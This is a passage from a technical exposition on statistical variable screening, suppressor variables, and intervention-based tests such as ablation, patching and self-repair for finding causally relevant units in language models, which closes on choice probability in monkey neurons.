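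In the earlier masking example, with one strong unit, fifty proxies and an independent unit, $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 19.6 if the proxies are correlated with one another only through the strong unit. The independent unit's correlation with the label is 0.37, so at most 142 units can score as high as it does, and it actually ranks 52nd. Condition 4 therefore limits how far down the list a masked unit can fall, but it does not prevent masking.

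### Three failures and an iterative remedy

Fan and Lv name three problems that arise when the conditions fail. Two are the masking and suppression described earlier. The third is collinearity, which makes selection harder in general because different sets of variables can then predict the outcome almost equally well.

Their remedy is iterative sure independence screening (ISIS). It alternates between screening and joint regression:

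1. Screen all the variables against the outcome and keep about $n/\log n$ of them.
2. Fit a joint regression to these survivors with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and keep only the variables with non-zero weights. The best-known method of this kind is the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Fan and Lv mostly use SCAD, whose penalty levels off for large weights.
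3. Regress the outcome on the variables kept so far and compute the residuals, the part of the outcome that these variables do not predict.
4. Screen the remaining variables against the residuals, apply the joint regression to the new survivors, and add those it keeps.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list reaches the chosen length.

The refusal example shows why this helps. With weights of 1 and −0.8 and a correlation of 0.8, the history unit scores zero and the weapons unit enters first. Regressing refusal on the weapons unit alone gives it a weight of 0.36, and the history unit's covariance with the residual is

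$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_{\text{history}},\, Y - 0.36X_{\text{weapons}}) = 0 - 0.36 \times 0.8 = -0.288$$

The residual has a standard deviation of 0.48, so the history unit's correlation with it is −0.6. The unit was undetectable in the first round but now stands out, with the correct sign. ISIS also deals with masking, because once the strong unit is in the model, its fifty proxies have no correlation with the residual and the independent unit ranks first.

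### Fan and Lv's simulations

With independent variables, plain screening does well. In one simulation with 200 samples and 8 relevant variables among 1,000, a list of 50 included all eight with high probability. In another, with 800 samples and 18 relevant variables among 20,000, the list had to hold about 500 variables to reliably include all 18. The $n/\log n$ rule would give lists of only 37 and 119, although Fan and Lv take these results as support for it.

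They then tested plain screening, the lasso and ISIS on correlated variables, with 200 simulated datasets per setting. Each method kept $n-1$ variables and succeeded if these included every relevant one.

In example I, three variables have weight 5 and every pair of variables has the same correlation $\rho$. Because the correlations are equal and the weights are positive, the three relevant variables have the highest true correlations with the response, and only sampling error can rank another variable above them. With 1,000 variables and $\rho = 0.5$, plain screening kept all three relevant variables in 14.5% of runs with 20 samples, 87% with 50 and 97% with 70. The lasso did so in 56% of runs with 20 samples and 100% with 50 or more. ISIS did so in every run, even with 20 samples.

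Example II adds a suppressed variable, with $\rho$ fixed at 0.5:

$$Y = 5X_1 + 5X_2 + 5X_3 - 15\sqrt{\rho}\,X_4 + \varepsilon$$

The new variable has a correlation of $\sqrt\rho$ with all the others. Its covariance with the outcome is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_4, Y) = 3 \times 5\sqrt\rho - 15\sqrt\rho = 0$$

The "hidden signature" variable has a weight of about −10.6, more than twice the size of any other, but its true score is zero. The inert variables also have a covariance of $15\rho - 15\rho = 0$ with the response, while the other three relevant variables have a covariance of 2.5. In their survey, Fan and Lv give a general recipe for hiding a variable this way when all pairs have correlation $\rho$, which is to subtract $J\rho$ times that variable from the sum of any $J$ others.

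Example III adds a fifth relevant variable, which has weight 1 and is uncorrelated with all the others. These are the success rates for both examples:

| Variables | Samples | Screening, II | Lasso, II | ISIS, II | Screening, III | Lasso, III | ISIS, III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 49% | 36% | 100% | 28.5% | 31% | 100% |
| 100 | 70 | 74% | 91.5% | 100% | 64.5% | 89% | 100% |
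| 1,000 | 20, 50 or 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Plain screening succeeds in example II mostly by luck. With 100 variables and 50 samples, the list has 49 places. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ take three, 46 are left for $X_4$ and the 96 inert variables. If these are all equally likely to get in, $X_4$ has a 47% chance, or 68% with 70 samples. The observed success rates are 49% and 74%.

With 1,000 variables, the same reasoning predicts success in roughly 5% of runs, but no run succeeded, because every inert variable has a correlation of 0.71 with $X_4$. When $X_4$ gets a high score by chance, the same random error tends to give the inert variables high scores too. To outrank 95% of them, $X_4$ would need a chance score about four standard errors from zero, which almost never happens.

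In the model Fan and Lv specify for example III, $X_5$ has a covariance of 1 with the outcome, while $X_4$ and the inert variables have zero, so $X_5$ ranks fourth in the true order. This contradicts their explanation that the example is difficult because $X_5$ has a weaker correlation with the outcome than the inert variables do. But the correlation of $X_5$ with the outcome is only about 0.16, and with 70 samples the random error is about 0.12, so many of the inert variables outscore it by chance. More data would fix this for $X_5$ but not for $X_4$, because its true covariance with the outcome is zero.

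ISIS's perfect record also depends on keeping a long list of variables. Fan, Samworth and Wu (2008), in *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection*, repeated example III with 1,000 variables but kept only $n/2$ of them. The original ISIS then found all five relevant variables in 36 of 100 runs with $n = 70$ samples, and in 72 of 100 with $n = 100$. They proposed a version that refits all the variables jointly in each round and can drop ones it chose earlier, which frees places on the list. This version found all five in 91 runs with 70 samples and 97 with 100.

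Fan and colleagues also tested yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to a label such as refusal. They generated the outcomes with a logistic regression model, using 400 samples, 1,000 variables, a list of 16 and the same kind of suppressed variable. Plain screening never kept all the relevant variables in 100 runs, while their version of ISIS always did. The best possible classifier using $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ is wrong 34% of the time, but adding the suppressed variable, $X_4$, reduces the error to 11%. In a more extreme case with 60 relevant variables, removing the suppressed one raises the error from 10% to 46%, barely better than guessing.

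### Which condition fails

Fan and Lv's example II violates both Conditions 3 and 4, so we cannot tell from it which violation makes screening fail. Dutta and Roy's two examples separate the two violations.

Their zero-covariance example arranges the variables in a row with an autoregressive pattern, so variables $k$ places apart have correlation $(1/4)^k$. The first and third variables are the two relevant ones. The first has zero covariance with the outcome, while the inert second variable has a covariance of 3. The largest eigenvalue stays below 1.7 however many variables there are, so Condition 4 holds comfortably and only Condition 3 fails.

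In the other example, every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.1. The four variables with weight −3.3 have a covariance of 1, so the ratio in Condition 3 is 0.3 and the condition holds. But with equal correlations, the largest eigenvalue is $\lambda_{\max} = 1 + (p-1)\rho$, which is about 201 for 2,000 variables. It grows in proportion to $p$, so if $p$ grows at least as fast as $n$, then $\tau$ is at least 1 and the theorem no longer applies.

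| Example | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Result of plain screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Lv, example I | holds | fails | keeps all relevant variables in 97% of runs with 70 samples, 1,000 variables and $\rho = 0.5$ |
| Dutta and Roy, autoregressive | fails | holds | drops the suppressed variable in 44% to 62% of runs, with no steady improvement as samples increase |
| Dutta and Roy, equal correlation | holds | fails | drops each of four variables in most runs, and in 96% to 97% with 1,000 samples |
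| Fan and Lv, example II | fails | fails | never keeps all relevant variables when there are 1,000 |

Neither condition is enough on its own. Condition 4 is also not necessary, since screening does well in example I, where all the weights are positive and correlation preserves the true order. When a dataset violates the conditions, the guarantee no longer applies, but screening may still rank the variables well.

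### When the iterative version has a guarantee

For years ISIS had good simulation results but no theorem to support them. Weng, Feng and Qiao (2013), in *Regularization after Retention in Ultrahigh Dimensional Linear Regression Models*, still described its theoretical properties as unknown. Their own method requires that inert variables not score too high, rather than that relevant ones score high. The top scorers are then safe to keep, and a joint regression can look for the remaining relevant variables.

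Zhang, Jiang and Lan (2018), in *On the sure screening properties of iteratively sure independence screening algorithms*, then proved that ISIS has the sure screening property without the second demand of Condition 3. The key idea is that suppression cannot hide every relevant variable at once. Write $f$ for the weighted sum of the relevant variables. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_k b_k \operatorname{Cov}(X_k, Y)$$

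If every relevant variable had zero covariance with the outcome, $f$ would have no variance, and there would be nothing to predict. So at least one relevant variable has a non-zero score. Likewise, in later rounds, if any relevant variables are still missing from the list, at least one of them is correlated with the residual.

An inert variable with a higher score may still be chosen over a missing relevant one. But the inert variable must then be correlated with the residual too, so adding it also reduces the unexplained variation. Zhang and colleagues show that each round removes at least a certain amount of that variation. Since the total is finite, the process can't go on indefinitely with a relevant variable missing. For the version that can drop variables, they prove only that all the relevant variables are on the list together in at least one round, though not necessarily the last.

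The proof replaces the assumption about marginal scores with one about eigenvalues. The sample covariance matrix of every small group of variables must have eigenvalues between two positive constants, $\tau_{\min}$ and $\tau_{\max}$. The upper limit is stricter than Condition 4 in one respect, because it may not rise with $n$. Variables with equal correlation $\rho$ violate this limit, since a group of $s$ of them has an eigenvalue of $1 + (s-1)\rho$ and the theorem allows $s$ to grow. The theorem therefore does not cover Fan and Lv's three examples, even though ISIS succeeds in all of them.

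The numbers in the theorem are also far from practice. The required number of rounds is at least

$$\frac{16\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,\tau_{\max}^3}{b_{\min}^2\,\tau_{\min}^4}$$

where $b_{\min}$ is the smallest relevant weight in absolute value. With an outcome variance of 1, a smallest weight of 0.2 and eigenvalues between 0.5 and 2, that is 51,200 rounds. Yet the total number of variables that pass the screens may grow only more slowly than the cube root of $n$, which excludes lists of length $n-1$ or $n/\log n$. The theorem establishes that iteration can overcome suppression in the limit. It gives a researcher with 4,000 prompts no usable list length.

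The guarantee also depends on the outcome being a weighted sum. In the earlier example, refusal depends on the product of two independent units. Regressing refusal on other, unrelated units leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with both, so ISIS still misses them.

### Sparse features and the conditions

Size is the smallest problem for a dictionary of sparse features. With 400,000 features and 4,000 prompts, the logarithm of $p$ is about 13, so Condition 1 is no obstacle. But having so many features does raise the correlation needed to pass the screen. Even if every other feature were unrelated to the label, a feature would need a sample correlation of about 0.05 with the label to rank in the top 482.

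Rarely active features often fall short of that bar. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts, and one feature fires on 4 prompts out of 4,000 and makes refusal certain whenever it does. Its correlation with refusal is only about 0.03, and its weight on the standardised scale is about 0.016, the same size as the random error $1/\sqrt n$. This violates the first demand in Condition 3, even if the feature is uncorrelated with the others. More prompts would help, especially prompts chosen to activate the feature.

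Condition 2 fails because a distribution that looks the same from every direction makes each variable symmetric around its mean, whereas a sparse feature is zero on most prompts and positive on a few. A yes-or-no label also does not have normal noise. Later work partly addresses this. *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality* (2009) extends the theory to a family of models that includes logistic regression, ranking each variable by how well it alone fits the outcome. *A benchmarking study of feature screening approaches across type 1 diabetes omics* describes many newer scores that have the sure screening property under looser assumptions about the data, but notes that they generally still need enough signal for a list of some length to capture the important variables. A variable like $X_4$ in the logistic simulations has no such signal for a marginal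 score to detect, because on its own it is statistically independent of the label.

Nobody knows whether Condition 3's limit on cancellation holds for a dictionary, because that depends on joint weights that nobody has. There is no general reason to expect it to hold, since a model could easily have one feature that promotes refusal and another that restrains it on the same prompts, like the weapons and history units.

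Even very weak correlations between features can cause problems for condition 4. The largest eigenvalue is at least $1 + (p-1)\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation over all pairs. With 400,000 features and an average correlation of only 0.01, it is at least 4,000. Consider a relevant feature whose correlation with the label is 0.1. If the features were uncorrelated, at most 100 could score that high, so a list of the top 482 would include it. With an eigenvalue of 4,000, the limit rises to 400,000, which is the whole dictionary. The actual number could be much smaller, but the theory no longer guarantees this.

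ISIS replaces these difficulties with others. Zhang and colleagues allow bounded variables, which suits sparse features better than Condition 2 does, although a binary feature that is on for one prompt in a thousand is 32 standard deviations above its mean when it fires. They also assume that the noise is independent of the variables, which is false when a weighted sum predicts a yes-or-no label. Near-duplicate features are a more serious obstacle. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the smaller eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 0.01. The bound on the number of rounds depends on the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue, so one such pair makes the bound 100 million times larger than it would be with a smallest eigenvalue of 1.

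## What counts as causally relevant, and how it is tested

A screen can give a score of zero to a unit with a large joint weight. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Some explainable AI researchers argue that zero is often the correct score.

### The case against suppressors

The argument began in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal of interest, $z$, together with a distractor $d$ such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

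$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The signal and the distractor are independent, so $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $z$. Yet the best predictor of $z$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly and gives both channels weights of the same size. Anyone who read these weights as a map of the signal would wrongly place it in both channels, and a surgeon relying on this map might cut in the wrong place.

In a second example, one channel has the same average in both experimental conditions, but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the informative channel. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. The uninformative channel's weight is large partly because of the scale of measurement, since it varies much less than the informative channel. After standardising both channels, its weight is less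 than half of the informative channel's, but still far from zero.

Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the predictor's output. For $x_1 - x_2$, this covariance is the variance of $z$ for the first channel and zero for the second. It is a marginal score with the predictor's output as the label, so for the surgeon's question, Haufe and colleagues recommend scoring channels one at a time.

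*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe and colleagues) turns this into a general requirement, the statistical association property, which says that a method may give importance only to variables statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods violate it and are therefore faulty on this view, including tests that remove or shuffle a variable and measure how much worse the predictions get. Suppose $d$ has a variance of 1. Removing $x_2$ leaves the predictor with $z + d$, so its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. Shuffling $x_2$ across examples makes the predictor subtract another example's heartbeat, so the error rises to 2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the same two-to-one ratio for a more general case in which the two variables share only part of their noise.

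Martin and Haufe show how giving importance to a suppressor can mislead. In their breakfast example, a patient's blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a patient with a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 98% if $C$ is 40, 66% if it is 60 and 7% if it is 80. The link between breakfast and diabetes appears only once the value of glucose, the collider, is known.

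Shapley values are a widely used measure of a variable's importance. They average how much the prediction changes when the variable's value becomes known, over every set of other variables that might already be known. This average includes the drop from 98% to 7%, so a large breakfast appears to protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, sets the other variables by intervention instead of observing them. If a doctor could set glucose directly to 135, the reading would carry no information about either breakfast or diabetes, so cc-Shapley gives breakfast zero importance.

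Because Martin and Haufe also consider marginal scores insufficient, cc-Shapley still accounts for combinations of variables. But it requires the full causal graph, and each added variable doubles the number of sets to average over, so nobody could compute it exactly for a large dictionary of features.

### The same example inside a network

Now suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are units in a network whose output is $f = x_1 - x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1, so $x_2$ is causally relevant even though it is uncorrelated with both $z$ and the output. It also matters in normal operation. If $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $d$ is normally distributed with variance 1, the sign of the output always matches $z$. Without $x_2$, the sign would be wrong 16% of the time.

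Haufe and colleagues discuss a nearly identical example and state that intervening on $x_2$ would leave the model's output unchanged. They mean an intervention in the world, such as a stronger heartbeat, which raises both channels equally and so leaves their difference the same. Inside a network, however, a researcher can change one unit without the other.

| Question | Test | Answer for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
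| Is it informative about $z$? | Compare its values across values of $z$ | No |
| Would a stronger heartbeat change the output? | Raise $d$, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise | No |
| Does the unit affect the network's output? | Raise $x_2$ and hold $x_1$ fixed | Yes |

Even cc-Shapley assigns $x_2$ a different importance for each of the two targets. If the target is $z$, the importance is zero. If the target is the output $f$, learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown, but changes it by $-x_2$ after an intervention sets $x_1$ (assuming $d$ has mean zero). The importance is the average of these two changes, $-x_2/2$. The disagreement is therefore about which target to explain.

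In their earlier work on suppressors, Wilming and colleagues distinguish the set of features that influence a model's decision from the set that depend statistically on the target. $x_2$ belongs only to the first set. They adopt the second as their standard because people often read explanations as facts about a disease or a brain. Someone who wants to know which units make a model refuse needs the first set, and for that purpose a method that gives $x_2$ a score of zero has missed a relevant feature.

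### When a joint weight is a causal effect

In $f = x_1 - x_2$, the joint weights equal the effects of intervening on each unit. The same is true whenever the output is a weighted sum of the measured units, the units do not affect one another, and everything that influences the output does so through them. Units in one layer are usually correlated because they share causes earlier in the network, but these causes do not bias the weights if they affect the output only through the measured units. The data must also vary enough to determine the weights. If two units always have the same value, for example, their separate weights cannot be determined.

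Transformers rarely meet these conditions. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so information can bypass any neuron in the layer. Information can also move from earlier tokens to later ones, so measuring a middle layer only at the last token misses some paths. After the final layer, the whole vector at the last token determines the next-token prediction, but the model rescales the vector first, so the output is not quite a weighted sum of its entries.

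Suppose an omitted variable $U$ affects the output with weight $g$. A regression on the measured units then gives unit $j$ a weight of

$$b_j + g\,\pi_j$$

where $\pi_j$ is the unit's coefficient in a regression that predicts $U$ from the measured units. In the refusal example, with weights of 1 and −0.8 and a correlation of 0.8, leaving out the history unit reduces the weapons unit's weight to 0.36. Raising the weapons unit by 1 while everything else stays fixed still raises refusal by 1. In the same way, an inert unit can get a non-zero weight by standing in for an omitted one.

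Sparse features always have an omitted variable, because an SAE does not reconstruct the model's vector $h$ perfectly. Write $e$ for the reconstruction error and $\mathbf{d}_k$ for the direction of feature $k$, and suppose the output is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, with weights $v$. Then, apart from a constant,

$$v \cdot h = \sum_k z_k\,(v \cdot \mathbf{d}_k) + v \cdot e$$

Raising feature $k$ by 1 adds $\mathbf{d}_k$ to $h$ and changes the output by $v \cdot \mathbf{d}_k$, which a researcher can calculate without a regression. Regression weights on the features also include whatever part of $v \cdot e$ the features can predict. If the SAE records only 90% of a feature's true strength, the other 10% goes into $e$, and the regression weight comes out 11% too large. If the dictionary has no feature for history, the whole history signal may end up in $e$, and the weapons feature gets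 a weight of 0.36 as before.

Nonlinearity also means that a unit may not have a single effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. They can put the activation from an altered prompt into the original run and measure how far the output falls, or put the original activation into the altered run and measure how far it rises. In a linear network, the fall and the rise are equal. The paper proves that the gap between them depends on how much the component changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how curved the rest of the network is between the two prompts.

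They compared the two measurements for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the rankings of heads from the two measurements had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task in which the prompts differed by one word. The correlation was 0.51 on indirect object identification with less similar prompts. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on the same task was 0.15.

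Putting one GPT-2 small head's original activation into the altered run raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58. Replacing that activation in the original run lowered the preference by only 0.29, so no single joint weight can match both numbers.

### Redundant units

Suppose two units always have the same activation, and a model refuses if either is active. Both units correlate perfectly with refusal, so both pass the screen. If a researcher then removes either unit alone, the model still refuses as before. Only removing both stops the refusals. Testing the units one at a time therefore makes two causally relevant units look like proxies. A joint regression cannot distinguish causes from proxies here either, because any two weights with the right sum fit equally well.

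Activating a unit gives a different result from removing it. If either of two units is enough to make a model refuse, removing one has no effect while the other is active, but activating either one causes refusal on prompts where both are inactive. If refusal requires both units, removing either one stops it, but activating one alone does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to methods that search for circuits, the connected sets of components behind a behaviour. Most of these methods work by removal, so they find all the connections that are needed jointly but not all the redundant ones. A method that deletes connections one by one keeps only the last redundant connection it tests. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of removal find none of the redundant connections.

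Chen and colleagues combined both kinds of search in GPT-2 small. Deleting the combined circuit harmed the model more than deleting a circuit with the same number of connections found by removal alone, which suggests that the usual searches miss working parts. The redundant connections they found almost always came from components with the same function.

Testing components one at a time can produce large errors. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers that reverse or sort sequences and found that removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as their individual effects predicted.

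### Self-repair

Some components compensate only when others fail. Wang and colleagues (2023) found the best-known case in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and several backup heads take over when they are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

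In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced 39% of the self-repair in the name-mover case to two heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads suppress less, which offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads of another model, Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated only partly, so removing them still had a small, noticeable effect.

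Self-repair also affects attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Kramár and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a component's direct effect and the opposing response of later components can nearly cancel in this estimate. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the estimate while blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time.

The correction does not solve the problem of a backup that stays silent until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that does nothing. A marginal score cannot detect it either, because an activation that never changes has no association with any label. They propose removing a known set of components first, then measuring how much each remaining component's effect grows. In the name-mover case, this method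 ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for AtP* and 60% for single removals. The proof describes an extreme case in which the backup is completely silent, whereas the real backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

The method also requires the researcher to know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads with similar overall effects, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. In eleven of twelve further tests, the growth in a component's effect agreed with its measured contribution to repair, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

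In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components are already active before anything is removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually weakened and reversed the signal in these neurons and measured the contributions of later components. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. One neuron in a Gemma model, for example, went from lowering the model's preference for the right answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

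Within the normal range of activations, the responses were nearly linear. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance in responses at two others, depending on the model. This fits an opposing effect that is always active better than a backup that switches on at some threshold. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and chose components whose output directions corresponded to words about truth or falsity, so 52 out of 68 is not an estimate for networks in general.

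In the refusal example, such opposition can distort a single-unit test. Suppose the history unit is in a later layer and the weapons unit drives it, which is why their correlation is 0.8. Lowering the weapons unit by 1 directly lowers refusal by 1. But it also lowers the history unit by 0.8, which raises refusal by 0.64, so refusal falls by 0.36 overall. This net effect equals the weapons unit's covariance with refusal, while its joint weight of 1 is its effect with the history unit held fixed. When units come from different layers, as in CorrSteer, the effect of an intervention can therefore differ from the joint weight even if everything is linear and nothing is missing.

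### Zeroing, averaging and shifting

"Removing" a unit can mean several things. Zeroing sets its activation to 0, mean replacement sets it to the unit's average over many prompts, and resampling uses its activation from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. Take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the first and 4 on the second. On the first prompt, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint of 5, and a dose of −1 moves it to 4. For a replacement value $v$, the dose is

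$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on this one.

Zeroing this neuron on the first prompt gives a dose of $2 \times 5/(-2) = -5$, which goes far beyond reversing its signal. On the second prompt, the dose is +5, which exaggerates the signal that zeroing is supposed to remove. Mean replacement works well for this pair if the average is 5. But for a pair with activations of 5.6 and 5.4, replacing 5.6 with 5 again gives a dose of −5, because the pair's contrast is so small. Researchers who use different kinds of removal may therefore disagree about a neuron only because they applied different doses.

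In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) studied an older type of language model with 1,300 units. They trained a procedure to choose a small group of units, and values for them, that would switch the model's next verb between singular and plural. About three units were enough in 99% of cases when the procedure set them at every word. One unit that it chose in all 25 runs had a value of about −0.05 for singular and 0.53 for plural. Zeroing this unit nearly sets it to its singular value, so it would have little effect on a singular sentence. Earlier work that zeroed units one at a time had missed this unit.

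For sparse features, zero is a more natural replacement value because it is their usual value. Replacing a feature's activation with its mean can set it to a value it never takes. For example, if a feature has an activation of 10 on 2% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.2. Zeroing the feature reveals nothing on the 98% of prompts where it is already off. Shifting it upward shows what would happen if it fired on those prompts, although a large shift may push the model into a state that no text would produce. Even if the shift changes the behaviour, the feature may play no part in producing that behaviour on ordinary prompts.

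Each method detects different units:

| Unit | Marginal score | Removing it alone | Raising it alone | Removing it after others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed unit, such as history with weight −0.8 | misses it | detects it | detects it | detects it |
| One of two duplicates, either of which is enough | detects it | misses it | detects it where both are off | detects it once the other is gone |
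| Backup that is silent until another unit fails | misses it | misses it | detects it if it can act directly on the output | detects it once the other is gone |
| One of two units that are both required | detects it, sometimes weakly | detects it | detects it only where its partner is on | misses it once its partner is gone |
| Inert proxy | wrongly flags it | correctly rejects it | correctly rejects it | correctly rejects it |

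Removing units in groups solves the problem of redundancy, but the result depends on which units are removed together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on the name task, which lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by more, about 4.8. The other 118 heads raised the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was replaced. There are also far too many possible groups to test them all.

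These limits affect any estimate of a screen's recall, the share of causally relevant units that it keeps. Nearly every unit in a network has some tiny effect, so a researcher first has to decide how large an effect counts. Removing each unit on its own will then identify suppressed units, so the researcher can check whether the screen dropped them, but it will miss many duplicates and backups. The estimated recall will be too low if the screen kept most of the units this test missed, as it tends to with duplicates, and too high if the screen dropped most of them, as it does with silent backups.

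## Choice-correlated neurons in monkeys and the effect of inactivating them

Neuroscientists have long scored single neurons by how well their activity predicts an animal's decisions. In a few areas of the monkey brain, they have also switched the neurons off to see whether the decisions change. The results of the two methods can conflict sharply.

### Choice probability and choice correlation

In a typical experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. The experimenter repeats the same ambiguous stimulus many times, and both a neuron's firing and the monkey's answer vary across repeats. *Choice probability* measures how closely the two are related. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) defines it as the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial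 with one answer than on a random trial with the other. A value of 0.5 means no relationship.

Choice probability is a marginal score against an output label because it depends only on one neuron's activity and the animal's choice. Holding the stimulus fixed prevents a neuron from scoring well merely because its activity and the choice both depend on the stimulus.

*Choice correlation* is easier to analyse. It assumes that the brain first forms a continuous estimate, such as the direction of motion, and then picks an answer by comparing the estimate with a threshold. The choice correlation $C_k$ of neuron $k$ is the correlation between its response and this estimate. Nobody can observe the estimate directly, so researchers calculate $C_k$ from the choice probability. For weak correlations and equally common answers,

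$$\text{choice probability} \approx \frac12 + \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,C_k$$

A choice correlation of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.59.

### The readout formula

Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out how this score depends on the way the brain uses its neurons. Suppose the estimate is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, with readout weights $w$. Let $S$ be the noise covariance, meaning the covariance of the responses across repeats of one stimulus, and let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of neuron $k$. The covariance of neuron $k$ with the estimate is then $(Sw)_k$, the variance of the estimate is $w^\top S w$, and

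$$C_k = \frac{(Sw)_k}{s_k\sqrt{w^\top S w}}, \qquad (Sw)_k = s_k^2\,w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} S_{kj}\,w_j$$

The numerator is the earlier covariance formula without the standardising.

A neuron with zero weight can therefore have a high choice correlation. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, considers a brain that reads out a large pool of similar neurons. If their noise has an average correlation of 0.2, each has a choice correlation of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. A neuron outside the pool whose noise has an average correlation of 0.1 with theirs has a choice correlation of $0.1/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.22$, or a choice probability of 0.60. If that average is 0.2 instead, its choice correlation is as high as that of the neurons that determine the choice.

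A neuron with a substantial weight can also be uncorrelated with the choice. Suppose 101 neurons all have variance 1 and weight 1, and one of them has a correlation of −0.01 with each of the other 100. That neuron's covariance with the estimate is $(Sw)_k = 1 - 100 \times 0.01 = 0$, so its choice probability is 0.5, even though raising its activity would shift the estimate as much as raising any other neuron's. An experimenter would need about 40,000 trials to distinguish a single correlation of −0.01 from zero.

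Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated 1,000 neurons and gave half of them zero weight in the decision. The ignored neurons still had choice probabilities above chance when their noise was correlated with that of the others. When the two halves shared no noise, however, the choice probabilities in one half depended on its weight and were at chance when that weight was zero. The version in which weights mattered was also a better fit to recordings from a brain area involved in sensing self-motion. Choice probabilities can therefore carry information about weights, but how much depends on how the noise is correlated.

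### When the brain reads its neurons optimally

The formula simplifies if the brain uses the weights that make its estimate as precise as possible. Write $f'_k$ for the rate at which neuron $k$'s average response changes with the stimulus. The best weights are proportional to $S^{-1}f'$, so $Sw$ is proportional to $SS^{-1}f' = f'$, and the noise covariance cancels out of the numerator. Apart from its sign, the choice correlation becomes

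$$C_k = \frac{\vartheta}{\vartheta_k}, \qquad \vartheta_k = \frac{s_k}{|f'_k|}$$

Here $\vartheta_k$ is the neuron's threshold, the smallest stimulus difference that someone could reliably detect from this neuron alone, and $\vartheta$ is the animal's threshold. If a monkey's threshold for telling headings apart is 2 degrees and a neuron's is 20 degrees, the neuron's choice correlation is 0.1.

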